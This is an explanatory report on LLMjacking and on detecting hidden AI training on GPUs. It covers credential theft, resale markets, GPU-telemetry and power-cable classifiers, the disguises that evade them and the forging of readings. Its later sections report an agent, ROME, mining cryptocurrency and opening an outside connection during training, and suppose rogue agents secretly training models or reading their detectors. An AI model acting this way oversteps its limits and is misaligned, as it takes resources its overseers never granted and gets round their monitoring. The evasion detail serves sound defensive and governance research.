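Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking in May 2024. Its first report, reproduced in malware.news' *LLMjacking*, describes a script that tested stolen credentials against ten AI services, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The script sent no genuine prompts. It only checked what each credential allowed, how large its quota was and, where possible, whether the victim logged the use of its models. Such a test can send a request with a deliberate mistake in it. If the service returns an error about the mistake rather than refusing access, the credential works. Wiz, another cloud-security firm, thinks the thieves avoided genuine prompts to escape detection.

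At first thieves used only models that the victim had already enabled. By September 2024, according to Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*, they were trying to enable models themselves, and the newest models could cost a victim more than $100,000 a day. Sysdig counted more than 85,000 requests to AWS's Bedrock on a single day that July, according to CyberInsider. Some thieves wanted free use for themselves, and others sold access to people who were banned by the AI companies or lived in sanctioned countries.

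The security firm Permiso found thieves using hijacked models to run sexual role-play chatbots, partly by setting up a honeypot, a decoy account meant to attract them. As SC Media reports, AWS applied its restrictions for leaked keys to the decoy on 1 August 2024, but they did not yet cover Bedrock. The decoy lost access to Bedrock on 6 August, a day after the thieves' calls reached the thousands. In October, AWS extended its restrictions to several of the requests the thieves had used.

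By early 2026, different groups were doing different parts of stealing AI inference. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, a report for Pillar Security (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), describes bots that searched the internet for AI servers without a password, often running Ollama or vLLM. On average two to eight hours later, machines linked to the marketplace silver.inc tried placeholder keys on the servers, listed their models and checked the quality of the answers. The marketplace then sold access to models from more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price.

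Pillar's decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions, or 972 a day. That total overstates the size of the operation, though other firms have repeated it as a measure. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate group probing MCP servers, which connect AI models to files and databases. A session on a decoy is also only an attempt, so the total doesn't measure how many real servers the thieves used.

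The victims whose servers silver.inc exploited were running their own models, and the thieves installed nothing, so a memory scan would have found only the legitimate model server. The bill wouldn't have changed either if the victim owned the hardware or paid a flat rate. The remaining signs would be extra load and requests from unfamiliar addresses. A password would have prevented most of these thefts.

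*Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) describes a May 2026 case that CrowdStrike investigated. The thief had a long-lived access key that could not use AI models, so they obtained temporary credentials, raised their permissions and completed the provider's requirements for model access in the administrative console. They then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, about 1,700 a second, before the provider's rate limit slowed them down. The requests varied in length and went to several models and regions, and CrowdStrike thinks many came from customers the thief was serving through the stolen account. The rate limit took effect faster than a person could have responded to an alert, and it did not require anyone to determine that the requests were stolen.

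In *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2 November 2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant describe break-ins at financial, retail, technology and transport companies. They saw charges above $100,000 in a single day, and $1 million in total at some companies, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). Often one group of criminals breaks in and another runs what Google calls an LLM Mixer, a service that pools stolen access and resells it.

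Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a mixer called Jet Night, which charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models. A comparable legal subscription costs $100 to $250, so Google believes Jet Night can profit only with stolen keys. One of its suppliers made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges.

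That comes to about $2 a call and $120,000 an hour. Even checking usage every 30 minutes would have let about $60,000 through. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* claims that costs can reach six digits in six minutes, which would require about eight times that hourly rate. Jet Night would have to sell more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to take in as much as the victim lost.

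Google's analysts contrast these spikes with the slow drain of cryptojacking. They predict in Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* that criminals will come to prefer LLMjacking to mining. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* reports that Jamie Collier of the same group told reporters the group had seen only a handful of cases at the start of the year. Companies are more likely to call in Mandiant over a $1 million bill than over a small one, so its cases are weak evidence of how many thieves take small amounts and go unnoticed.

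### One break-in, step by step

Brucato and Clark (2026), in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, reconstruct a break-in that Sysdig observed on 28 November 2025. The intruder searched for storage folders with names typical of AI tools and found a user's AWS keys in folders that the victim had left open to the internet. These folders also held data for an AI application. The table gives the main steps, timed from the theft of the keys.

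| Time | What the intruder did | What a defender could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 0:06 | Listed the account's services and guessed the names of administrator roles | A burst of listing requests, and failed guesses |
| 0:08 | Rewrote an existing program so that it issued keys for an administrator | Changed program code and new keys |
| 0:11 | Created a user called backdoor-admin with full rights | A new administrator |
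| 0:58 to 1:51 | Called nine models a total of 13 times | Models that nobody in the account normally uses |
| 1:42 | Failed five times to start a large GPU machine, then ran a smaller one for five minutes | Requests for unusual machines |

Before calling the models, the intruder checked whether the AWS account logged its model requests in detail, and found that it didn't. They also had to accept a sales agreement before using some of the Claude models. They lost access after an hour and 51 minutes, and by then had used 19 different identities.

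The 13 calls would hardly show up in the request counts of a company that uses AI. The GPU machine cost $32.77 an hour, so five minutes cost less than $3, far below the anomaly of more than $100 needed to trigger AWS's default cost alert. The early steps were much easier to spot. Sysdig has rules that detect changed program code, new access keys and new administrator rights, all of which would also catch an intruder preparing to mine cryptocurrency.

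Brucato and Clark can't tell what the GPU machine was for. The intruder left a script to install software for training AI models, download training code from a web address that doesn't exist, and start training. The nonexistent address is one of several signs that a language model wrote the script. The intruder may have wanted to train a model or to sell time on the machine. The script would also have opened a remote-access page to the whole internet, so the intruder could have returned to the machine after the victim cancelled the stolen keys.

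### Whether patience hides a thief

To catch stolen calls, a company can watch for new identities, unfamiliar addresses, unusual models or regions, a jump in volume, and attempts to find out whether logging is on. The thieves above showed several of these signs because they were in a hurry. Another thief might have a working credential, want to keep it for a year, and need only a modest amount of inference.

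A thief with a stolen identity doesn't need to create a new one, but some do. Red Sky Alliance's *LLMjacking* reproduces the security company Fortinet's account of a thief who used an administrator's key to create a new user, signed that user up for models and began calling them. TechRadar describes another who kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts to get round rate limits, while checking the billing page to see how much the victim owed. The control plane can log all these changes, but a thief who only uses the stolen identity makes none.

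Even the login can be genuine. A group that Google tracks as UNC6993 set up a fake portal and persuaded visitors to sign in to the real AI service and paste in a block of data that contained their active access token. The thief didn't need to enter a password or pass any second check because the visitor had already done so. Attackers can also hijack a gateway, a program that some companies use to send all their AI requests to several model providers. Help Net Security reports that an attacker exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, a common gateway, to turn ordinary keys into administrator credentials. Requests sent through a hijacked gateway reach the model provider the same way as legitimate ones.

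Address checks are easy to get round too. The intruder in Sysdig's case used a tool that changed address with every request, which is itself unusual. A patient thief would do better to work from a machine inside the victim's cloud. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes an attacker who did this while stealing thousands of other organisations' credentials, so the traffic came from legitimate addresses.

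Calls to models that a company doesn't normally use are a good signal of a thief who tries out different models. Brucato and Clark also recommend blocking every model that the company doesn't use. AWS lets an organisation do this regardless of a user's permissions. A patient thief can get around both measures by calling the company's most-used model in its usual region. Region is a poor signal anyway, because AWS can spread one customer's requests over several regions to handle more of them.

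In several of Mandiant's cases, the thieves switched on AI services that the victim wasn't using. Mandiant advises watching for such changes first, but a patient thief avoids them by choosing a victim that already uses AI. The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026) reports that Truffle Security found 2,863 working Google keys on public web pages, where developers had put them for harmless purposes such as displaying a map. When someone at a company later enabled Gemini in the same project as an old key, that key could call Gemini as well. An alert about the change would have pointed to an employee. Google has since begun blocking leaked keys that try to use Gemini.

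New AI use also has many innocent causes. Fortinet advises defenders not to act on a company's first use of Bedrock unless there is a second sign, such as an unfamiliar address or a run of refused requests. Employees often adopt AI tools without approval. In a 2025 IBM study cited by the Cloud Security Alliance, 20% of organisations had suffered a breach linked to such tools, and unapproved use without a breach must be even more common.

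Staying within normal volume limits how much a thief can use. Suppose a company sends an average of 2,000 requests a day to a hosted model, with a standard deviation (the typical daily variation) of 200. A detector that flags days more than three standard deviations above the average would flag any day with more than 2,600 requests. A thief who adds 200 requests a day would trigger it about once every six weeks, on what looks like a busy day.

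But the thief's requests come every day, while chance variation averages out. The standard deviation of an n-day average is 200 ÷ √n, which is 67 after nine days. By then the extra 200 a day is three standard deviations above normal, so a detector that compared averages over several weeks could find this thief fairly quickly. As with spending, though, ordinary growth in the company's own use would look the same.

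A reseller could do very little with 200 requests a day. Jet Night's customers pay for unlimited use, and the service has announced several outages, probably because victims found the thefts and cancelled the keys. A reseller therefore has to take as much as possible from each key before it stops working. An AI system that needed another model's help only a few times an hour could stay within 200 requests a day for as long as the key lasted.

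Defenders can also check the AWS control plane's log, which records which identity called which model and when. According to AWS's *Resource Hijacking*, an entry in its catalogue of attack techniques, customers can look back over the last 90 days, one region at a time, and must set up a separate record to keep entries longer. Without that record, a company that discovered a year-long theft could trace only the last three months.

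Bedrock can also record the details of each request, including the prompt, but this setting is off by default. Thieves tend to check the setting before they start, as the intruder in Sysdig's case did. A program that only calls a model rarely has a reason to check it, so a check is a useful warning sign, though security tools and administrators check it too. A patient thief can skip this step and assume that the company records everything.

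The thief then has to send prompts that look like the company's own. Permiso's decoy recorded character names that also appeared on a public role-play site, a circumstantial clue to where the stolen access was going. The same prompts in a bank's records would be nearly conclusive evidence of theft. A thief who wanted programming help would be much harder to spot at a software company, where a person or another model would have to read employees' prompts to have any chance of detecting the theft.

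A decoy key works better against a patient thief, because no employee has a reason to use it and even a single request is strong evidence of theft. Entro's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes an experiment in which the security firm deliberately leaked working AWS credentials. The first probes came 17 minutes later on average. The method catches only thieves who pick up the decoy, so it might miss someone who stole one particular credential from one employee's computer.

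### Models planted in a victim's cloud

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 8 September, reports on planted models. ynet's *גוגל*, an Israeli account of the findings, says that a China-linked spying group called UNC6508 breaks into cloud environments and installs open-source models there. The group targets research and intellectual property, including AI research, at universities and at medical and defence institutions in North America. Running its own models gives it expensive computing for free and bypasses the monitoring that AI companies build into their commercial services. Ticong's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (2026) says, a little more cautiously, that outside monitoring is reduced.

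A company that hosts a model can act on the prompts it receives. When another China-linked group tried to use Gemini to design a framework for automated break-ins, Google disabled the group's accounts and other assets. If the group had run an open-source model on a victim's machine, no AI company would have received its prompts. The victim's cloud provider would normally see little more than processor use and network traffic, though the victim could read the prompts if it knew the model was there.

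But the intruder has to set up machines, as a miner does, and this leaves traces that a stolen inference call would not. One of Mandiant's cases from the same September report left many such traces. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* describes how the intruder got into a victim's Google Cloud environment with an access token that a developer had exposed by mistake. ITmedia doesn't link this intruder to China.

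The intruder switched on Gemini Enterprise and started high-performance machines. They installed the LiteLLM gateway and Manus, an AI agent, as a service open to the internet, and changed the firewall to allow outside connections. They created an account with editing rights and copied its key out so they could return. They searched the victim's databases for more keys and ran a program that used the victim's data to answer questions. Finally, they requested a larger quota of NVIDIA RTX 6000 GPUs and kept several machines running at the victim's expense, each with 48 virtual processors.

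This intruder combined a hosted model with a system of their own, and nearly every step went through the control plane. Microsoft's responders look for signs like the request for more GPUs when they investigate mining. The whole sequence would be alarming at a company that had never used AI, but at one with an AI team it would resemble the first week of a new project, when someone turns on the service, sets up a gateway, opens a notebook and asks for GPUs. The public address and the account with broad rights would be more suspicious, but hurried developers make those mistakes too.

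### Permission instead of type of work

Mining on a company's server is nearly always unauthorised, so a detector that recognises mining will usually have found theft. Stolen inference is harder to identify because inference is often the server's intended use. An employee and a thief may run the same program and model on the same machine, so the detector has to distinguish them by whether they have permission.

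Fortinet says that a call made with a stolen but valid identity cannot be told apart from legitimate use by looking at the request alone. The model provider treats it as ordinary use and charges the customer. To detect the theft, a detector needs information from outside the request, above all a record of who may use which model for what.

That record is more useful when the permitted use is narrow. An online shop's support chatbot might call one small model from one address and talk only about orders. A request from it for computer code would be out of place even with a valid key, and Google has seen people manipulate support chatbots into writing code for free. The shop could block anything outside the expected pattern with little disruption. A research laboratory lets its staff run almost any model in almost any way, so a list of permitted uses would exclude very little.

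Companies can also issue credentials that expire sooner and grant narrower rights, as Morin (2026) recommends in *LLMjacking*. A key that expires after an hour may be worthless to a thief who copied it from a public web page. But a thief who controls a machine that receives a fresh credential every hour gets each new one too.

When an AI agent misuses its own access, its task is unauthorized even though its access is valid. A company could require every request to include an assigned job number and reject requests without one. The agent might attach a valid number to work that nobody assigned, so the company would also have to compare the prompts with the job. It can do that for calls to a hosted model if it records them. If the agent runs a planted model instead, its prompts bypass the checking system, so the company has to find the model before it can check them.

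## Telling AI training from other work on a GPU

Hidden training produces no prompts for a company to compare with an assigned job, and account records and memory scans are little help at a company that develops AI. But a GPU behaves differently when it trains a model than when it does other work, and two studies published in 2026 used that difference to detect training without reading any code, data or weights. Their classifiers were about 97% and 98% accurate. Both did worst on disguised LoRA fine-tuning, which needs fewer resources than other kinds of training.

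### What training adds

When a model answers a prompt, the GPU passes the text through the model's layers to calculate an output. This is called a forward pass, and inference consists only of forward passes. Training adds two steps after the forward pass. In the backward pass, the GPU works back through the layers to calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error. In the weight update, it changes the weights to reduce that error.

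The backward pass takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass, so training on a given number of tokens needs about three times as much energy as running the model on them. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, call this a fundamental constraint. An evader can redistribute the energy use or train less, but can't reduce training's energy use per token to that of inference.

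Training uses more energy per token than forward passes alone. A monitor could use this difference to detect training if it knew how many tokens the GPU had processed, but it usually doesn't. For example, a GPU that draws about 600 watts could process 3 million tokens an hour in forward passes or about 1 million in training. An electricity meter would show about 0.6 kilowatt-hours for an hour of either.

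A company that serves its own model could compare the energy a GPU used with the number of tokens in the customer requests it handled. If a GPU handled requests totaling 1 million tokens but used enough energy for 3 million, the company would have to explain the extra energy use. A cloud provider doesn't have a token count for a machine that a tenant controls, and a tenant who reported one could exaggerate it.

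Rahman and Tajdari cite measurements from Microsoft's data centres showing that training tends to use more power than inference. Inference servers often sit idle between requests, and when a model writes its answer one token at a time, the GPU spends much of its time waiting for memory. But inference can also be intensive. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training configurations on an H100 and measured how much arithmetic the GPU did for each byte it moved to or from memory. In 101 of them (35%), the ratio fell within the range for training.

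For this reason, their classifier looks mainly at how the readings change over time. In the version they propose for use, the step that separates training from inference doesn't use absolute levels of power, memory use or clock speed. Rahman and Tajdari still consider power draw a valuable signal, and they added total energy use to the classifier's inputs partway through the study. But high power draw alone is poor evidence of training. The energy constraint matters more as a cost to the evader, who has to pay for any extra work that hides the training.

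### Nine readings a second

Rahman and Tajdari used NVML, NVIDIA's library for monitoring its GPUs, to take readings once a second. They recorded how busy the processor and the memory were, the amount of memory in use, the power draw, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the data passing into and out of the GPU. They found that taking these readings didn't measurably slow the GPU. In earlier research, a more detailed profiling tool had made jobs 13 to 54 times slower.

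The researchers made 1,404 recordings, totalling about 117 hours of GPU time, on nine GPU models ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-centre chip. Of these recordings, 867 were of training, which they disguised in 421 cases. Another 352 were of inference, on models with up to 671 billion weights. The other 185 included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video processing and idle GPUs.

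The researchers divided the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as the variation in power and how regularly it rose and fell. They trained a random forest, the type of classifier that worked best in the 2019 mining study. In the proposed version, one forest classifies the work as AI or not, and another classifies the AI work as training or not.

The classifier was 98.2% accurate on runs left out of its training data. It detected 98.9% of the windows of AI training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Five-second windows gave almost the same accuracy, so a monitor could raise an alert soon after a job begins.

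These tests were stricter than those in the mining study, where the classifier had always trained on other recordings of the programs it was tested on. Rahman and Tajdari also left one whole workload at a time out of training, and the classifier still averaged 97.6% accuracy on that workload when it was undisguised. When they left out all recordings from one GPU model, accuracy on undisguised work stayed above 99%. However, a classifier trained on only one consumer GPU was often wrong more than half the time on data-centre chips, so a provider would need recordings from a variety of hardware.

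Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they didn't test some common kinds of work, including servers that answer many users at once and systems that process large amounts of data for other purposes. The load on a busy chatbot server rises and falls with its users' activity, and nobody knows how often the classifier would mistake that for training.

### Twenty kinds of disguise

The researchers then tried to defeat their own classifier. In each of five rounds, they invented disguises aimed at its current weaknesses, then retrained it on recordings of those disguises. They developed 20 families of disguise in all.

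The table shows the share of disguised AI training that the classifier detected. In the third column, the classifier had trained only on undisguised work. In the last column, it had trained on other disguises but not the one being tested.

| Round | Kind of disguise | Trained on no disguises | Trained on other disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how heavily the GPU works | 6–96% | 59–100% |
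| 2 | Using less memory or imitating other programs | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combining several methods | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | Spreading the work across GPUs | 72–100% | At least 99.6% |
| 5 | Exploiting knowledge of the classifier's internals | Not tested | 43–87% |

A classifier trained only on honest users is inadequate, since it missed one disguise completely. Adding some disguises to its training data made it much better at detecting others. On average, it then detected 95.2% of AI training under a disguise it hadn't encountered, or 92.2% if the average includes the two white-box families of disguises, in which the evader knows how the classifier works.

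These averages give every family equal weight, but an evader would look for the one that works best. One first-round disguise escaped detection 41% of the time, even though the evader had no inside knowledge. An evader with inside knowledge who also used LoRA escaped 57% of the time.

Once the classifier had trained on a disguise, it detected every later recording of it, including the white-box ones. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders have the advantage, but they knew which recordings contained hidden training because they had made them. In a real data centre, a successfully disguised job would look like ordinary inference to the provider, so nobody would label it as training. The provider can retrain its classifier only on disguises that someone has discovered or thought of.

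The classifier did best on training that used several GPUs, because the chips have to exchange data in a pattern that is hard to conceal. Rahman and Tajdari consider single-GPU training much less important, since proposed regulations target the most powerful models, which companies train on thousands of chips. Single-GPU training matters more with rogue AI, because an agent that takes hundreds of GPUs from its company will probably be noticed by other people who need them. An agent that finds one idle GPU could use LoRA to adapt an existing model, and the classifier did worst in that case.

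An AI system that can program might also avoid standard tools. All the disguises in the study used PyTorch, the usual software for training models. Rahman and Tajdari say that an evader might be able to alter a workload's behaviour more finely by writing custom low-level GPU code, but they didn't test this.

### Measuring current from outside the chip

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, took measurements from the power cable of a single NVIDIA H200 instead of using the GPU's own readings. They clamped a probe around the cable to pick up the magnetic field created by changes in the current, much as MagTracer does for mining. The probe takes 10 million samples a second.

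The dataset contained 930 five-second recordings of undisguised work. It covered 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, each running inference and three kinds of training, and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. A random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even on models left out of its training data. Labeling every recording "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

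The probe can't measure average power, because it doesn't respond to steady current or to changes slower than 34 cycles a second. The classifier's accuracy therefore can't come from the extra energy that training uses. According to Gargiulo and Kulp, training stands out because of the weight update, a step that inference doesn't have. They expect memory speed to limit the GPU during this step, which would explain why the GPU's current drops briefly.

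This pattern is slow enough to detect with much simpler equipment. When the researchers kept only about 38,000 samples a second, accuracy was still about 95%.

They also tested four disguises, which added 680 recordings. Two changed how the training program scheduled or paced its work, and the other two mixed full training or LoRA with decoy inference. They trained the detector on three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It detected at least 99% of the training for every disguise except LoRA mixed with decoy inference, where the 95% confidence interval across the 17 models was 48% to 88%.

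LoRA's weight update took up only about 1% of each disguised recording, so it hardly changed statistics calculated over the full five seconds. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that changes the forest's label from inference to training if the recording contains a single brief, deep drop in current with the right mix of frequencies. This raised detection of disguised LoRA to at least 98%.

The 98% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers designed the rule after finding out which disguise escaped. They set its threshold using only undisguised recordings, choosing the lowest value that added no false alarms. When they set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others, it did add false alarms. The rule might also fail against an evader who knew that it depends on this drop.

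Gargiulo and Kulp say that measuring at high speed appears to make evasion substantially harder than it was in the NVML study. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Rahman and Tajdari's 43% comes from disguises designed with knowledge of their classifier, while Gargiulo and Kulp describe their own four as initial tests and not a comprehensive evaluation. They also misquote the earlier study's average accuracy for unseen disguises as 98.2%. It was 95.2%, and 98.2% was the accuracy across all the recordings.

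The inference recordings are also limited because the GPU only processed prompts and never generated answers, while real servers do both. Processing a prompt is the part of inference most like training, so including only this part may have made the test harder in one respect. But the false-alarm rate could be higher or lower on a server that also generates answers, with pauses of varying length. All 1,610 recordings came from the same card.

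### The cost of hiding

Each disguise slowed training. On the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp give figures, the evader lost between 28% and 69% of the speed of ordinary full fine-tuning, so a ten-hour job would take between 14 and 33 hours.

The loss matters most in large projects. A company that secretly trained a leading model on thousands of GPUs might have to pay for two or three times as many GPU-hours, which Rahman and Tajdari consider unaffordable at that scale. Someone running a ten-hour job on a single stolen GPU loses at most a day. An AI agent that isn't paying for the GPU loses only time, though the extra hours increase its risk of discovery.

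The figures also assume that the evader has no use for the decoy inference. On a machine that answers customers' requests all day, most of the inference is work the company wants done anyway.

### What a flag is worth

Hidden training is rare, so the problem with mining alerts applies here too. Suppose that one window in 1,000 on a group of GPUs contains training. With the NVML classifier's error rates, 1,000 windows would produce about 0.99 correct flags and 30.6 false ones. The share of flags that are correct is

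0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 30.6) ≈ 3%.

At the same rate, a GPU that ran inference around the clock would produce about 88 false flags a day.

The classifier gives each window a probability of being training, so a provider can reduce false flags by raising the threshold for flagging. Rahman and Tajdari expect cloud providers to do this to avoid bothering customers, and regulators to accept more false flags to miss less training.

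Judging an hour of readings together would remove random false flags but, as with the mining counters, not those that recur throughout a job.

Even a correct flag shows only that the GPU is training a model, which many customers do lawfully. If 20% of a provider's GPU windows contained lawful training and one in 10,000 contained hidden training, about 89% of the flags would be correct, but only about one in 2,250 would come from hidden training. Lawful training raises the share of flags that are correct but makes them less useful for finding abuse.

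The classifier is more useful when someone knows which GPUs should be training. For example, a company might assign 600 of its 1,000 GPUs to training and 400 to answering customers' requests. If an agent secretly trains a model on two of the 400, applying the classifier only to those 400 will produce about 14 flags at any one time, two of them correct. An engineer could check all 14 in an afternoon.

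But if the agent hides its job among the 600 training GPUs, the flags don't help, because the company already knows those GPUs are used for training. The agent might take over a machine while the machine's approved job is paused, or train an approved model on data that nobody approved. To find either, the company has to compare each job's code, data and results with what it authorised, which it can't do from NVML readings or the current in the power cable.

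Both classifiers would label a stolen copy of a model as inference. So only the step that separates AI work from other work could help find one, and only on GPUs that a company doesn't use for AI, such as those used only for video processing.

### Whether the evader knows the detector

Rahman and Tajdari call their white-box round a "disaster scenario for governance", equivalent to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its classifier. On that view, the 43% result reflects an unlikely case, and a regulator should expect something closer to the 95.2% average.

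The LessWrong forum post *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload* disputes this. Its writer, a newcomer to the field, argues that two states that distrust each other will accept a detector only if both can inspect it, so an evader would know how it worked from the start. The writer wants detectors to rely on physical effects that are hard to fake, so that publishing the method does little harm.

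Even if a detector is kept secret, a rival state might find out how it works. Cankaya's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a monitoring system that rival countries could add to existing data centres. In the LessWrong version, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, Cankaya assumes as the hardest case that both countries have the world's most advanced hacking capabilities.

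A cloud provider that monitors its own customers is in a better position, because it doesn't have to show them the detector and can change it without notice. Many customers would have neither the skill nor the motive to steal the detector. This is closer to what Rahman and Tajdari have in mind. But they have released their classifier and invited others to defeat it, so a provider that used it unchanged would immediately face evaders with full access to the model.

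Inside an AI company, the answer depends on what the company's agents can read. If an agent works on the company's code and the detector is stored with that code, the agent has the same knowledge as the evader in the fifth round. Keeping the detector in a system that agents can't read would be an easy precaution, though an agent could still learn about published methods.

The LessWrong writer also suggests publishing the method but keeping the timing of the measurements secret. Suppose an evader trains without a disguise 10% of the time to save effort, and an inspector takes 20 measurements at random moments. The chance that at least one falls in an undisguised period is 88%. To avoid this, the evader would have to keep up the disguise all the time, with all the effort that takes. Secret timing doesn't help against an evader who does that.

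The writer concedes that cost may not deter people who plan catastrophic misuse, since they can pay and wait. Against them, the writer has more trust in chip location checks, chip registers, and the ability to switch chips off remotely.

It is not yet clear how much a white-box evader gains in the long run. Rahman and Tajdari ran one such round, with two families of disguise. They call for more rounds to find out whether the classifier becomes harder to beat in general or someone who knows its internals can always find another way around it.

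### When the readings are false

All the NVML results depend on the readings being genuine. NVML is software, so whoever controls the machine it runs on may be able to change what it reports. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, say that anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that even the H100 has no built-in way to keep a tamper-proof record of its use. The false readings could be copied from an approved job. Gargiulo and Kulp note that no improvement to the classifier can solve this, because the data it receives would match an innocent workload.

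The severity of the problem depends on who is hiding the training. Rahman and Tajdari consider a cloud tenant who controls only their own programs, and a data-centre operator who controls everything. Even a thief with full rights on a virtual machine can't alter readings that the provider takes from outside it. An AI agent that has gained administrator rights on its company's servers is in much the same position as a dishonest operator.

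To keep an operator from tampering with the monitoring, Rahman and Tajdari say the hardware would need three protections. The monitor has to get its readings from a part of the chip that the operator's software can't alter. The chip has to sign the readings with a key built into the hardware and include a new random number from the inspector each time, so that nobody can substitute old readings. The machine has to check at startup that nobody has replaced the monitoring program, for example with one that labels everything as inference.

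Several groups have proposed hardware of this kind. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes adding a separate processor to monitor the AI chip, with both inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that could report the size of a training run without revealing the model, and chips that stop working without a valid licence. It describes protecting such hardware against well-funded attackers, possibly including governments, as an open problem.

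Existing security features solve only part of the problem. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode encrypts the work on a GPU, but Monfared and colleagues point out that researchers have already broken it at low cost and that NVIDIA doesn't claim it protects against advanced physical attacks.

Measuring power outside the computer can reveal false GPU readings. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a smart plug and compared its power use with the GPU's reported power across 49 workloads. For ordinary work, the two measurements rose and fell together almost watt for watt. Some disguises also kept the main processor busy, and the rest of the computer then used 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 for ordinary AI and scientific work. The GPU's own readings didn't show this difference. Someone faking the GPU's reported power would need to keep it consistent with the plug's readings.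 This is harder to check in a data centre if one meter covers several machines.

Gargiulo and Kulp's probe avoids forged readings, but an inspector has to install it and make sure nobody tampers with it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes such sensors among six ways for countries to check each other's large AI projects. The others are security features on chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues expect that it will be possible to get around the technical methods until much more research has been done. The methods that rely on people could start sooner, but they need someone who knows about the violation, and an AI agent that trained a model by itself might have told no one.

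Monfared and colleagues tried to detect hidden work on a GPU without trusted hardware. They sent the GPU a puzzle and timed its answer. A GPU that is secretly doing other work has less capacity left for the puzzle, so it answers more slowly. On an NVIDIA T4, one type of puzzle took an average of 19 seconds when the GPU was otherwise idle, 33 seconds when it was also running a small language model, and 52 seconds when it was running a larger one.

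The puzzle requires a random search, as mining does, so the time to find a single answer varies by chance. Averaged over 25 answers, the time per answer has an uncertainty of about a fifth, which gives 19 ± 4 seconds for the idle GPU and 33 ± 7 seconds for the one running the small model. Collecting 25 answers takes 8 to 14 minutes, during which the puzzles use power and slow down legitimate work.

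In another of their tests, the inspector fills 60 of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory with random data and, at unpredictable times, asks for a calculation that needs all of that data. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the answer arrives more than a third of a second late. The test hardly slows other work, but it leaves little memory for lawful jobs.

Both tests measure how busy or full a GPU is. Neither can separate training from inference, or a hidden job from an approved one, so they suit GPUs that are supposed to be idle, such as reserved machines overnight. Monfared and colleagues didn't set alarm thresholds or measure how often alarms would be false.

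## Cases in which AI agents took computing power or entered systems without permission

Engineers built most of the detectors described so far to catch human thieves, and researchers staged the jobs they used to test the classifiers for detecting hidden training. There are few real cases involving AI agents. In the clearest one, an agent mined cryptocurrency on its developers' GPUs without being asked. In 2026, a security firm caught an agent that people had built to mine on stolen machines. That same year, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems.

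### Mining during training

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, describes the training of ROME, an agent that writes software and does other tasks by running commands. Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task, a program scores the result (for example, by running tests on the code), and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt runs in its own sandbox with limited network access, and the system can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once.

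Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations coming from the training servers. Some alerts were for attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and others were for traffic that resembled cryptomining. The team treated this as an ordinary security incident, probably caused by a badly configured network or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred across several training runs, with no pattern in their timing.

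The team then compared the times of the alerts with its system records and training logs. The suspicious traffic coincided with particular attempts in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed the agent starting the commands that led to it. In one instance, the agent opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address that could have let someone there control the machine. It also used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. The task instructions did not include these actions, and the agent did not need them to complete the tasks.

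The team doesn't say when this happened, how much the agent mined or how long it had been mining before the first alert, so we can't tell from this case how quickly a firewall catches an agent.

### What the firewall could see

The mining alerts relied on traffic between a miner and its pool. If the agent had instead used the same GPUs to run a language model for its own purposes and kept the output on the servers, it would have sent out no unusual traffic for a mining rule to match.

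The alerts about the internal network didn't depend on what the agent was computing, so they would have worked just as well if the agent had been running a model. So would a rule that lets training servers contact only a short list of outside addresses.

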